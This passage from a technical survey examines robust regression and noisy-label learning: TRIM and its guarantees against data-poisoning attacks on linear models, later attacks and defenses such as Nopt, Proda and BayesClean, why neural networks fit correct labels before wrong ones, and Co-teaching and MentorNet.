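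The main experiments used the whole dataset as the sample. Haddock and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to 200 points after adding large errors to 5% or 10% of the responses, and set β equal to the true corruption rate. Quantile filtering came closer to the true polynomial than ordinary SGD did. The minimum-loss rule stalled almost at once, because one of the 200 points nearly always has a loss close to zero. Adding ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to all the responses did not change this pattern. Without this noise, and with 10% to 40% of the responses corrupted, the best β was close to the true rate, or slightly below it at the higher rates.

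Haddock and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Cai and colleagues as evidence that samples of logarithmic size may suffice under additional assumptions. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Jeong and colleagues of SGD on the absolute loss, a method that limits the effect of each bad response without selecting points.

### The guarantees side by side

The table omits constants and, except for trimmed maximum likelihood, logarithmic factors. All the regression results assume clean inputs.

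| Method | Corruption | Tolerated share ε | Error left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORRENT | Adaptive, responses | Small constant | σ | One least-squares fit per round, few rounds |
| ITLM, arbitrary responses | Adaptive, responses | Unspecified constant | σ | Same as TORRENT |
| ITLM, random responses | Responses unrelated to inputs | Unspecified constant | At most σ^(3/2), plus σ√(d/n) | Same, with faster convergence at low noise |
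| CRR | Oblivious, responses | About 1% | σ√(d/n) | d³ + nd in total |
| AdaCRR | Oblivious, responses | 1 − C/log log n | σ√(d/n)/(1 − ε) | About log n fits, each on a fresh batch |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood, linear model | Adaptive, responses | Unspecified constant | σε log(1/ε) | Up to 1/ε² refits for σ ≥ 1 |
| Quantile-filtered SGD, k > 2s | Arbitrary smooth, nonnegative losses | Below 20% at best | Zero, if there is no noise | k losses and one gradient per step |
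| Quantile-filtered SGD, any k | Bad points rarely selected, with bounded gradients | Depends on π | Squared error proportional to π | k losses and one gradient per step |

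## TRIM and poisoned linear regression

All the regression guarantees so far assume that the attacker does not change the inputs. Jagielski and colleagues drop this assumption. Their attacker tries to make a linear model predict badly on new data and can add any points within the range of the training data, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1. In their experiments, the added points make up at most 20% of the resulting training set. They justify this limit with cases such as crowdsourcing, where an attacker can realistically control only a small fraction of the participants.

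The models have many features, so the training loss includes a penalty on large weights:

L(S, θ) = average squared residual on S + λΩ(w)

Here S is the set of training points, w is the vector of feature weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In ridge regression, Ω(w) is half the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them all toward zero. In LASSO it is the sum of their absolute values, which sets some of them exactly to zero.

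### The attacks

The optimization-based attack searches for the poisoned points that maximize the trained model's error on clean data. This is a nested problem, because changing the poisoned points also changes the model the victim trains. The attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, and solves the problem with either the real training data (white-box) or a substitute dataset (black-box). Jagielski and colleagues adapted an earlier attack on classifiers as a baseline. Their strongest version produced errors up to 6.83 times as high as the baseline's, partly because responses in regression are continuous and the attacker can optimize them along with the inputs.

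The statistical attack needs much less information than the optimization attack. It requires only estimates of the mean and covariance of the training data and the ability to query the model. It takes about a tenth of a second on the house-price data, while the optimization attack on ridge regression takes 337 seconds. The statistical attack is usually less effective, although it did 11% more damage on the loan data with LASSO.

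Without a defense, the optimization attack raised the error to as much as 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. In the health data, the model predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 20% poison, the dose predicted by LASSO changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. Poison made from substitute data was usually about as harmful as poison made from the real data. The two exceptions were on the house-price data, where the optimization attack with substitute data produced 0.48 times the error of the same attack with real data for ridge regression, and 1.78 times for LASSO.

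Both attacks target a model trained on all the data. Neither attacker tries to anticipate a defense that discards points.

### The algorithm

TRIM applies select-and-refit to the penalized loss. Let n be the number of clean points and p the number of poisoned ones. The user has to supply p, and TRIM keeps n of the n + p points, so the trim fraction equals the corruption rate.

TRIM first fits the model to n points chosen at random. The penalty affects the fits but not the selection, because the model is fixed during selection and the penalty is the same for every choice of points. The termination proof for select-and-refit therefore still applies, and in the experiments TRIM converged in at most a few dozen rounds.

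TRIM's random start offers little protection. Unlike the very small subsets in FAST-LTS, a random subset of n points contains about the same share of poison as the whole dataset, and TRIM draws only one. In the earlier example with four points on y = x and a bad point at (10, 0), TRIM without a penalty would start from four of the five points. It reaches the correct slope only if the draw leaves out the bad point, which has a probability of one in five.

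### What the guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues prove an error bound that requires no assumptions about the clean data or about how the attacker chose the poison. Let D be the clean set and θ* the model that minimizes the penalized loss on it. Let θ̂ and K be the model and kept set with the lowest penalized loss among all models and all sets of n points. The proof has three steps:

1. The clean set has n points, so it is itself a candidate for the kept set. The best candidate can be no worse, so L(K, θ̂) ≤ L(D, θ*).
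2. At most p of the points in K are poisoned, so K contains at least n − p clean points. Call n − p of them D′. Squared residuals are never negative, so their sum over D′ is no larger than their sum over K.
3. The sum over K is at most n · L(K, θ̂), because the penalty is never negative either. Dividing by the number of points in D′ gives

average squared residual on D′ ≤ n/(n − p) · L(D, θ*).

With α = p/n, as in the original paper, the factor is 1/(1 − α), and D′ contains a fraction 1 − α of the clean points. In terms of the corruption rate ε, the factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

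| Poison as a share of all data (ε) | Poison divided by clean points (α) | Clean points covered | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.2% | 95.8% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 88.9% | 1.13 |
| 16.7% | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 25% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 40% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 3.00 |

Jagielski and colleagues give the factor as 1.25 for α = 20%. It is 1.33 at the highest poisoning rate in their experiments, where poisoned points make up 20% of the whole training set.

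The bound applies only to the global optimum, which TRIM may not reach. In the five-point example, the clean loss is zero, so the theorem implies that the global optimum fits at least three of the four clean points perfectly. But when TRIM stops at a slope of 0.12, the three clean points it keeps have an average squared residual of 3.6.

Even at the global optimum, the clean points outside D′ can have arbitrarily large error. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to ten clean points. Eight are at x = 0, half with a response of 0.1 and half with −0.1, and the other two are (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1). The clean slope is 1, and the average loss is 0.01. An attacker adds two points at (1, −9), so α is 20%. TRIM's global optimum keeps the two poisoned points and drops the two clean ones at x = 1, because the total loss on the kept set is then 0.08, compared with 0.10 for keeping all ten clean points.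 The slope becomes −9. The eight clean points in the kept set still have an average loss of 0.01, within the bound of 0.0125, but the average over all ten clean points is about 20. That average grows without limit as the attacker moves the poisoned points further down.

Jagielski and colleagues argue that when α is small, the error on D′ should be close to the error on all the clean data, whatever the model and whichever points D′ contains. This would be reasonable if D′ were a random sample, but it consists of points that TRIM keeps because the poisoned model fits them well enough. Such points can be very unrepresentative, as in the example, where the eight points at x = 0 carry no information about the slope. A condition on the spread of the inputs rules out such cases for TORRENT and ITLM, but TRIM's theorem has no such condition.

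### Results on health, loan and house-price data

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on predicting warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and used a third of them, about 467, as clean training points, to which they added up to 117 poisoned ones. After preprocessing, the datasets had 167, 89 and 275 features. All results are averages over five runs.

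The comparison included Huber regression, RANSAC and RONI ("reject on negative impact"), a method from spam filtering. RONI trains models with and without a point and rejects the point if it harms performance on a small validation set. The table shows results for ridge regression on the house-price data under the strongest attack, along with average running times on that dataset.

| Defense | Error relative to the unpoisoned model | Running time |
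|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | |
| Huber regression | about 198 | 7.86 s |
| RONI | 71.1 | 15.69 s |
| RANSAC | 4.66 | 0.33 s |
| TRIM | at most 1.01 | 0.02 s |

Huber regression and RONI increased the error here, even though Jagielski and colleagues tried five settings for Huber regression and used the best. They report in one passage that TRIM's error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in most experiments across the three datasets, and in another that this was true of all of them. With LASSO on the house-price data, TRIM's error was 6.42% lower than the unpoisoned model's.

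"Manipulating Machine Learning" attributes the failure of the older methods to poisoned points that resemble the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because TRIM would also have trouble with points that fit the clean pattern. The paper's analysis of the attack shows that maximizing the damage moves a poisoned response away from the clean model's prediction. Such a point may have ordinary values for each feature and still have a high loss under the clean model, so TRIM discards it once its own model is roughly right. The paper also reports that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the permitted range. Points there have high leverage, and Huber regression is not robust to them. RONI fails because it tests points individually, and each poisoned point has little effect by itself.

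In an independent test, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*) poisoned 26 datasets with an attack that manipulates only the responses. TRIM reduced the damage here too, even though they set its expected share of poison to 14% regardless of the true rate.

### Dispersed poison and the Proda defense

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed an attack called Nopt in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*. The earlier attack maximizes the model's error on clean points, whereas Nopt maximizes the loss on the combined training set, including the poison already added, so it spreads the data out as much as possible. They tested Nopt on the same three prediction tasks and on bike rentals.

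At 20% poison, Nopt produced a higher error than the earlier attack on every dataset and every type of linear model. For LASSO, the error rose from 0.085 to 0.10 on house prices and from 0.049 to 0.15 on bike rentals. But Wen and colleagues attribute this advantage to Nopt's effect on training-set error, which Nopt maximizes. A model can have a high error on a training set full of outliers without predicting clean data any worse, so these figures are not enough to conclude that Nopt does more harm.

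Wen and colleagues measured the error after a defense on the points that the defense kept. When TRIM was used against Nopt, this error was below that of the clean data on the house-price, loan and health datasets and about equal to it on bike rentals. These results are not evidence that the model has recovered, because TRIM chooses which points to keep by minimizing the error on them. The first step of its guarantee already implies that the best kept set has a loss no higher than that of the clean set.

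An error lower than the clean data's may even be a bad sign. TRIM keeps exactly as many points as there are clean ones, so if it had removed all the poison, it would have kept the clean set and had the same error. A lower error from the same kind of fit means that TRIM dropped some clean points and kept poisoned ones in their place. The fits may not have been comparable, though. On bike rentals, the clean data had an error of 0.015 under LASSO, but the error after Wen and colleagues' own defense was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is smaller than a LASSO penalty would normally leave.

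Their defense, Proda, replaces TRIM's single start with many smaller ones:

1. Draw many random groups of g points and fit a model to each group.
2. For each model, keep the n points closest to it and refit.
3. Return the kept set with the lowest average squared residual.

This is close to FAST-LTS with one select-and-refit round per start, but the groups are larger than the minimum needed to determine a model. Larger groups give more accurate first fits, and in the experiments Proda usually needed them to match TRIM. But they are less likely to be free of poison, so Proda has to draw more of them. The FAST-LTS formula gives the number of groups, with g in place of the number of parameters. The table assumes 20% poison and uses Wen and colleagues' setting of δ = 0.00001 for the chance that no group is clean.

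| Points per group | Groups needed | Published running time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 | 0.04 seconds |
| 28 | about 5,900 | 6 seconds |
| 50 | about 807,000 | 13 minutes |
| 60 | about 7.5 million | 2 hours |

Wen and colleagues calculated these times from the number of fits instead of measuring them. The same calculation gives an average of 0.021 seconds for TRIM. They consider Proda more efficient because its running time is known in advance, whereas TRIM could try an exponential number of subsets before stopping. But that number is only an upper limit from the termination proof, and nothing in the experiments suggests that TRIM comes near it. Proda's running time, by contrast, grows exponentially with the group size in every run.

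Proda's group size must also exceed the number of features. Wen and colleagues used only three to eight features per dataset when they tested the defenses, citing computational limits. With all 275 features of the house-price data and 20% poison, Proda would need at least 6 × 10²⁷ groups, while TRIM took 0.02 seconds with the same number of features.

### Tests of TRIM in 2026

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker a second aim, to keep the poisoned points close enough to the clean model's predictions to avoid detection. They varied the weight of this aim and let poison make up as much as 45% of the training data. The attacker knows the data and the model but not which defense the victim uses.

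In one of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' synthetic examples, limiting how extreme the poisoned values could be was enough to defeat TRIM. It rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and the resulting line was further from the clean line than a fit to all the data. In another, they gave TRIM the true number of poisoned points, and it still began to miss some of them when they exceeded about 24% of the data. They suggest that this much poison pulls the fit so far toward the poisoned points that clean points have losses just as high. This is compatible with TRIM's guarantee, which at 24% covers only 68% of the clean points and doesn't apply if the rounds end in a local minimum.

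They also used four real datasets, on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, and averaged the results over ten random splits. TRIM usually helped when there was little poison and did worse as the share of poison grew. Proda and SEVER, a defense that scores points by their gradients, followed a similar pattern. When the attack put most of its weight on stealth, most of the defenses gave a higher test error than no defense. Results for small neural networks were worse overall.

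Part of the harm probably comes from the trimming itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM to reject 40% of the points at every poisoning rate. Discarding that much of a clean normal sample leaves an efficiency of only about 13%, by the efficiency formula for LTS. A stealthy attack also raises the undefended error less, so removing the poison helps less.

In contrast to the 2018 results, TRIM sometimes did badly even against attacks that were not designed to be stealthy. Besides using a different trim fraction, the newer experiments replaced clean points with poisoned ones instead of adding poisoned points, used models with no regularization penalty, and trained TRIM with a fixed number of gradient steps. The published results do not separate the effects of these differences.

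Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defense that doesn't require an estimate of the amount of poison. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a variance for each prediction, and uses this variance to set the cutoff for rejecting a point. Poison that disagrees with the clean data increases the estimated variance, so the cutoff adjusts to the data. BayesClean did better than most of the other defenses once the poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, and was competitive with them at low rates when the attack wasn't designed to be stealthy.

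Harmful poison can be hard to tell from clean data even when the attacker isn't trying to hide it. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies database indexes that use linear regression to predict where a key lies in sorted order. The poisoned keys are right next to legitimate ones, which, according to the paper, makes them hard for Huber regression and RANSAC to detect or mitigate.

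## Why neural networks give mislabeled points high loss early in training

A linear model with few parameters cannot fit many unrelated errors at once, so most wrong labels keep a high loss. A large neural network can fit all of them, and with enough training the loss of every point approaches zero, so ranking by loss no longer separates good points from bad. Selection by loss is useful for such networks only because they usually fit most of the correct labels first.

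### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, without changing any settings. A network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted 100% of the random labels, but its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

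In experiments that randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, networks fitted every mixture perfectly, but their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks were therefore learning the real pattern and the errors together. Fitting random labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time, so the period in which loss helps distinguish mislabeled points from correctly labeled ones can be short.

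It is still unclear why networks that can memorize anything predict so well on real data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) addresses the same question. The order in which networks learn is easier to explain.

### Shared patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) investigated whether networks also fit real data by memorizing it. They trained a network for a single pass over the data, repeated this 100 times with different starting weights and data orders, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong. When random noise replaced the inputs, the error counts varied between examples no more than chance would predict. Real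 data contain patterns that many examples share, and the network learns the simplest ones in its first pass.

Arpit and colleagues then randomized 20% to 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels but hardly affected accuracy on real data.

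*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared what different networks learn from the same data and found one way to learn true labels but many ways to memorize random ones. This fits the idea that true labels share a pattern that random errors lack.

### Why the correct labels have more influence at first

The truck pictures in the earlier example come from a ten-class dataset where 40% of the labels are wrong. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 10%. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, a training image raises the score of its recorded class in proportion to one minus that class's probability, and lowers the score of each other class in proportion to that other class's probability. Averaged over all the trucks, the first update changes the scores as follows, in arbitrary units.

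| Score | Random errors | Pair errors (all "automobile") |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Automobile | −0.06 | +0.30 |
| Each other class | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Trucks look alike, so an update from one truck image also changes the network's output for the others. When label errors are random, training on a truck labeled "frog" raises its "frog" score, but updates from the other trucks together lower it. Its loss therefore tends to rise at first while the loss of correctly labeled trucks falls. With pair errors, where mislabeled trucks are all labeled "automobile", the errors reinforce each other and the "automobile" score rises too. The losses of the two groups then separate only because the "truck" score rises faster.

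*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) proves that a linear classifier also learns the correct labels first and memorizes the wrong ones later. In the paper's model, the inputs of two classes are centered at v and −v, where v is a unit vector, and vary randomly with standard deviation σ in each of p dimensions. The ideal classifier measures how far an input lies in the direction v.

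Suppose 200 of 1,000 training points are mislabeled, p = 900, σ = 0.3, and the weights start at zero for simplicity. In the first gradient step, each correct label pushes the weights toward v and each wrong one pushes them away, for a net push of 800 − 200 = 600 units toward v. Each point also pushes the weights toward its own random variation. These variations are nearly perpendicular to one another in 900 dimensions, so this push mostly affects the point's own score, moving it about σ²p = 81 units in favor of its recorded label.

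After one step, a correctly labeled point has therefore moved on average about 681 units toward its recorded label, while a mislabeled point has moved about 519 units away from its recorded label and toward its true class. Individual points vary around these averages by about 200 units, so the losses of the two groups hardly overlap.

The advantage of the correct labels then disappears. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) rewrites the loss to show that cross-entropy weights each point by one minus the probability of its recorded label. Suppose the model gives every point's true class a probability of 80%. The 800 correct labels then have a weight of 0.2 each and the 200 wrong ones 0.8 each, so they balance exactly along v. Further training mainly changes the individual directions, where each wrong label now has four times the weight of a correct one.

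Liu and colleagues' theorem describes both stages. Early in training, the share of mislabeled points that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from about 50% to over 99.99%. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label. The result holds for large samples if the labels are wrong at random, σ is small enough, and p lies between the number of correct labels and the total number of points. The proof covers corruption rates up to 25%, and Liu and colleagues say it extends easily to any rate clearly below 50%.

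They observed the same sequence in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class for many mislabeled images, but it eventually memorized the wrong labels.

### Clustered data and early stopping

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove a related result for a nonlinear network. They make four main assumptions:

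- The inputs form K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all points in a cluster have the same true label.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ.
- At most a share δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong.
- The network has one wide hidden layer, and training minimizes squared loss by gradient descent.

The network predicts the true label for every training point, including the mislabeled ones, after on the order of K steps, up to factors that depend on how distinct the clusters are. The wrong labels don't have to be random, because the theorem limits only their share in each cluster.

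We can see why such a limit is needed if we suppose that the network first learns each cluster's average label. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the average moves by at most 2ρ, so the true label remains the nearest one if 2ρ is below δ/2, that is, if ρ is below δ/4. The theorem's limit is half that, δ/8, which allows 25% wrong labels per cluster for two classes at −1 and 1, but only 2.8% for ten classes evenly spaced over the same range.

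The proof examines how sensitive the network's predictions are to changes in its weights. Some weight changes shift the predictions for a whole cluster, and gradient descent makes these quickly. Fitting a single wrong label requires changing the prediction for one point but not for its close neighbors, and the predictions are much less sensitive to the weight changes that do this. Li and colleagues show that to fit different labels on two nearby inputs, the weights must move at least roughly in proportion to the difference between the labels divided by the distance between the inputs. A mislabeled point therefore takes longer to memorize the closer it is to correctly labeled points.

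In one experiment on 400 synthetic points in two clusters, 30% of the labels were randomized, so about 15% were wrong. After 80 training steps, the mislabeled points had higher losses than the correctly labeled ones, with a clear gap between the two groups. After 4,500 steps, the two loss distributions overlapped. On CIFAR-10, with training stopped early, the losses of the two groups were nearly separable when 30% of the labels were corrupted at random, but overlapped when 50% were.

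### The conditions for ranking by loss

These theories explain why correct labels have an early advantage, but not which kinds of label error leave a usable difference in loss. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, address this with an argument that rests on five premises:

1. Every input has exactly one true class.
2. The chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Write T(i, j) for the probability that a point of class i receives the label j.
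3. The network minimizes the expected cross-entropy over the whole noisy distribution, not just over a finite training set.
4. T(i, i) is larger than every other entry in row i and in column i.
5. We compare only points with the same recorded label.

A network that minimizes the expected cross-entropy outputs the true probability of each label. For an input of class i, it gives label j the probability T(i, j), so a point of class i recorded with label j has a loss of −log T(i, j).

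The row condition makes the true class the network's top prediction. The column condition justifies selection by loss because it gives real trucks a lower loss than any other points labeled "truck".

A trained network only approximates this ideal. Gui and colleagues prove that two losses stay in the correct order if every output differs from its ideal value by less than half the gap between the two relevant entries of T.

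| Label errors | Loss of correct labels | Loss of wrong labels | Allowed error in each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% | 0.51 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Random, 80% | 1.61 | 2.42 | 0.06 |
| Pair, 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Pair, 60% | 0.92 | 0.51 | None, because the order is reversed |

When label errors are random, correct labels have lower loss than wrong ones until 90% of all labels are wrong. For pair errors, the limit is 50%. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Gui and colleagues, wrong labels could have lower loss than correct ones when the flipping probability reached 50% or 60%, both for pair errors and for errors between similar classes.

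Memorization ruins the ranking because it pushes the network's predictions far outside the allowance. For a truck labeled "frog" under 40% random errors, the ideal probability of "frog" is about 0.04, but a network that has memorized the label gives it a probability close to 1. The theorem does not involve training time, so the early-learning results are needed to explain why a network might be close enough to the ideal partway through training.

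Gui and colleagues varied the distance from the ideal by training on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the noisy data. With more data, the gap between the losses grew and the selected points contained fewer errors. Each point's loss fluctuated a lot between epochs (passes over the training data), so they averaged it over training.

Using this average, they kept a share of the points equal to the share with correct labels. When each label had a 40% chance of being flipped, 93.7% of the kept labels were correct for random errors on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only 69.7% were correct for pair errors. Selecting points at random would have given about 60%. For pair errors on CIFAR-10, 84.7% of the kept labels were correct. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which may leave the network further from the ideal.

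The restriction to points with the same recorded label matters because most methods rank all the points together. Suppose only 35% of the deer in a dataset are labeled correctly, with the errors spread evenly over the other classes, and 40% of the cats are labeled "dog". If the remaining labels are correct, T meets the row and column conditions. But under the ideal network, the correctly labeled deer have a loss of 1.05 and the cats labeled "dog" have a loss of 0.92, so a method that ranks all the points together would discard those deer before the mislabeled cats.

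Gui and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with labeling errors between similar classes, such as bird and airplane. Images in half the classes had a 40% chance of being mislabeled, and the rest were labeled correctly. Ranking points by loss within each recorded label raised the share of correct labels among the selected points from 92.0% to 95.0%.

### Ambiguous inputs and difficult examples

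Errors that depend on the input violate the second premise, and Gui and colleagues leave this case to future work. By their calculation, if annotators would label a blurry truck "automobile" 55% of the time, the ideal network gives "automobile" a probability of 0.55 for that image. The wrong label then has a loss of 0.60, lower than the correct label's 0.80. A larger training set with the same errors would only bring the network's losses closer to these values.

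Correctly labeled points can also have high loss because they are difficult. Arpit and colleagues trained a network on data whose labels they had not corrupted and found examples that it consistently misclassified after one pass. Discarding high-loss points at that stage would remove these examples.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100 and compared the correct labels with the wrong ones. It used a margin-based measure of how strongly the network favored the recorded label over the others during training, rather than the loss at one moment. Under cross-entropy, the two groups' scores had distinct distributions that overlapped moderately. The paper attributes the overlap to partial memorization of the wrong labels, but correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn would have a similar effect.

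When systematic errors are a minority in each class, the network can still favor the correct labels early in training, as in Shen and Sanghavi's CIFAR-10 test. But the gap in loss between correctly labeled and mislabeled points is smaller than with random errors, so difficult examples and differences between classes can more easily obscure it.

### Pretrained models and rare classes

Many classifiers now start from a pretrained model. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) kept three pretrained image models fixed and trained only a small two-layer classifier on their outputs. Their main dataset contains 25,331 pictures of skin lesions in eight classes. They measured the losses with DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabeled images.

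| Label errors | Mean loss, correct labels (standard deviation) | Mean loss, wrong labels (standard deviation) | Overlap of the distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 1.36 (0.66) | 2.23 (0.88) | 53.2% |
| Random, 40% | 1.58 (0.56) | 2.12 (0.62) | 60.7% |
| Similar classes, 40% | 1.23 (0.63) | 1.62 (0.80) | 61.0% |

Li and Wang put the usual overlap at 20% to 30% when training also adapts the pretrained model, and conclude that selection by loss fundamentally fails in their setting. Their data don't support such a strong conclusion. With an overlap of 61% and two equally large groups, the best rule based on loss alone would misclassify half of the overlap, or about 30% of the points.

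The points with the lowest losses were also correctly labeled much more often than the overlap suggests. With 40% of the labels wrong, Li and Wang kept the 40% or so of points with the lowest losses. Of these, 95.2% had correct labels under random errors and 82.2% under errors between similar classes. They recommend instead keeping points whose recorded label matches the model's prediction, which reached 82.2% and 79.2% when the same shares of points were kept. But when they kept about 60% of the points under errors between similar classes, selection by loss reached only 68.4%, compared with the 60% expected from random selection. In this setting, selection by loss can find a fairly clean subset, but it cannot keep most of the correctly labeled points without also keeping many mislabeled ones.

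Rare classes are a more serious problem. In the clustered model, the gradient from a cluster is proportional to its size, so a network learns a small cluster more slowly than a large one. Correctly labeled points in a rare class can therefore have high loss at the same time as mislabeled points in common classes. If the method discards the rare-class points, the network has even fewer examples to learn the class from, and the loss on those points stays high.

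Li and Wang saw an extreme case with Co-teaching, a method in which two networks select low-loss points for each other. With 40% label errors between similar classes, the final model correctly classified none of the test images from three rare classes. Those classes had 253, 253 and 628 training images, while the largest class had 6,705. A model trained in the ordinary way on all the data correctly classified at least half of the test images in each of the three. Co-teaching's overall accuracy was still 68.1%, so this failure would be easy to miss. The failure did not occur on a more balanced dataset of blood cells.

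Results for pretrained language models are less encouraging. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) added 20% or 40% label errors to SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and found that the losses of correct and wrong labels coincided throughout training. With two classes and 40% errors, the ideal losses are 0.51 for correct labels and 0.92 for wrong ones, so overlap is not surprising. At 20%, they are 0.22 and 1.61, which a network near the ideal should separate clearly. The model was probably far from the ideal, perhaps because it memorized the errors quickly, but the published results do not establish the cause.

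A gap in loss measured under one training setup may not appear under another, even with the same data and the same errors. Ou and Zhang found that changing only the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the gradient steps over time, could make cross-entropy appear robust to wrong labels and make supposedly robust losses vulnerable to them. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that the losses of correctly labeled and mislabeled points separate at 20%, 50% and 80% random errors, and more clearly after 200 epochs than after 50. But it uses a special loss that stops fitting points beyond a threshold, so these results are weak evidence about cross-entropy.

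## Co-teaching and other small-loss methods for noisy labels

When a network's own losses determine which points it trains on, its early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Suppose a picture of a truck labeled "frog" happens to have a low loss early in training, so it is selected. Training on it lowers its loss further, which makes it likely to be selected again. The same thing happened with the bad point at (10, 0) in the line-fitting example. The problem is worse for a large network, because it can fit a wrong label without fitting the other points any worse.

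Researchers developed the best-known methods for this problem between 2017 and 2020, mostly on image classifiers trained from scratch. The accuracies from that period are a poor guide to current performance, but the ideas behind the methods still matter.

### MentorNet

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) starts from self-paced learning, an older method that trains only on points whose loss is at most λ and raises λ as training goes on. For a fixed λ, this amounts to replacing each loss ℓ with min(ℓ, λ), so a point whose loss exceeds λ has no effect on the fit, as in the penalized version of LTS.

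MentorNet replaces the fixed threshold with a second, smaller network that gives each point a weight between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the point's loss, the difference between that loss and a running average of a chosen percentile, the recorded label, and the stage of training. To learn good weights, it needs some examples with checked labels. These can come from another dataset, and Jiang and colleagues trained it on a small part of CIFAR-10 for use on CIFAR-100. Without checked examples, MentorNet has to imitate a fixed rule such as the self-paced threshold. The main network's own losses then determine what it trains on, so it again risks confirming its mistakes.

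### Two networks that choose for each other

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They repeat three steps for each mini-batch, a small random batch of training points:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every point in the batch.
2. Each network selects the share R of the points with the lowest loss under its own model.
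3. Each network takes a gradient step on the points that the other one selected.

After T epochs, the share kept is

R(T) = 1 − ε · min(T/Tₖ, 1)

with Tₖ = 10 in the main experiments. The trim fraction therefore rises from zero to the corruption rate over the first ten epochs and then stays there. Han and colleagues keep everything at first because the networks have not yet started to memorize wrong labels. They assume that the user knows ε or can estimate it.

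With ε = 25% and a batch of eight, each network selects all eight points in the first epoch, seven after five epochs, and six from the tenth epoch on. Here is an invented batch from the period when each network selects six.

| Image | Recorded label | Loss under A | Loss under B | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both |
| 2 | Correct | 0.2 | 0.1 | Both |
| 3 | Correct | 0.3 | 0.4 | Both |
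| 4 | Correct | 0.4 | 0.3 | Both |
| 5 | Correct | 0.9 | 1.1 | Both |
| 6 | Correct, but a difficult image | 1.6 | 0.8 | B |
| 7 | Wrong | 1.2 | 2.1 | A |
| 8 | Wrong | 2.5 | 1.9 | Neither |

Network A wrongly selected image 7, which is mislabeled, instead of image 6. But A trains on B's selection, which contains only correct labels, so this training does not reinforce A's mistake. Network B trains on A's selection, including image 7.

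Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with several other methods, including Decoupling, loss correction and the self-paced version of MentorNet. Decoupling trains two networks only on points where their predictions differ. Loss correction estimates how often each class receives each wrong label and adjusts the predictions accordingly. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs.

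| Dataset and label errors | Ordinary training | Decoupling | Loss correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 0.2% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, random 50% | 66.1% | 81.2% | 79.6% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, random 20% | 94.1% | 95.7% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 48.9% | 51.5% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
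| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 25.2% | 25.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
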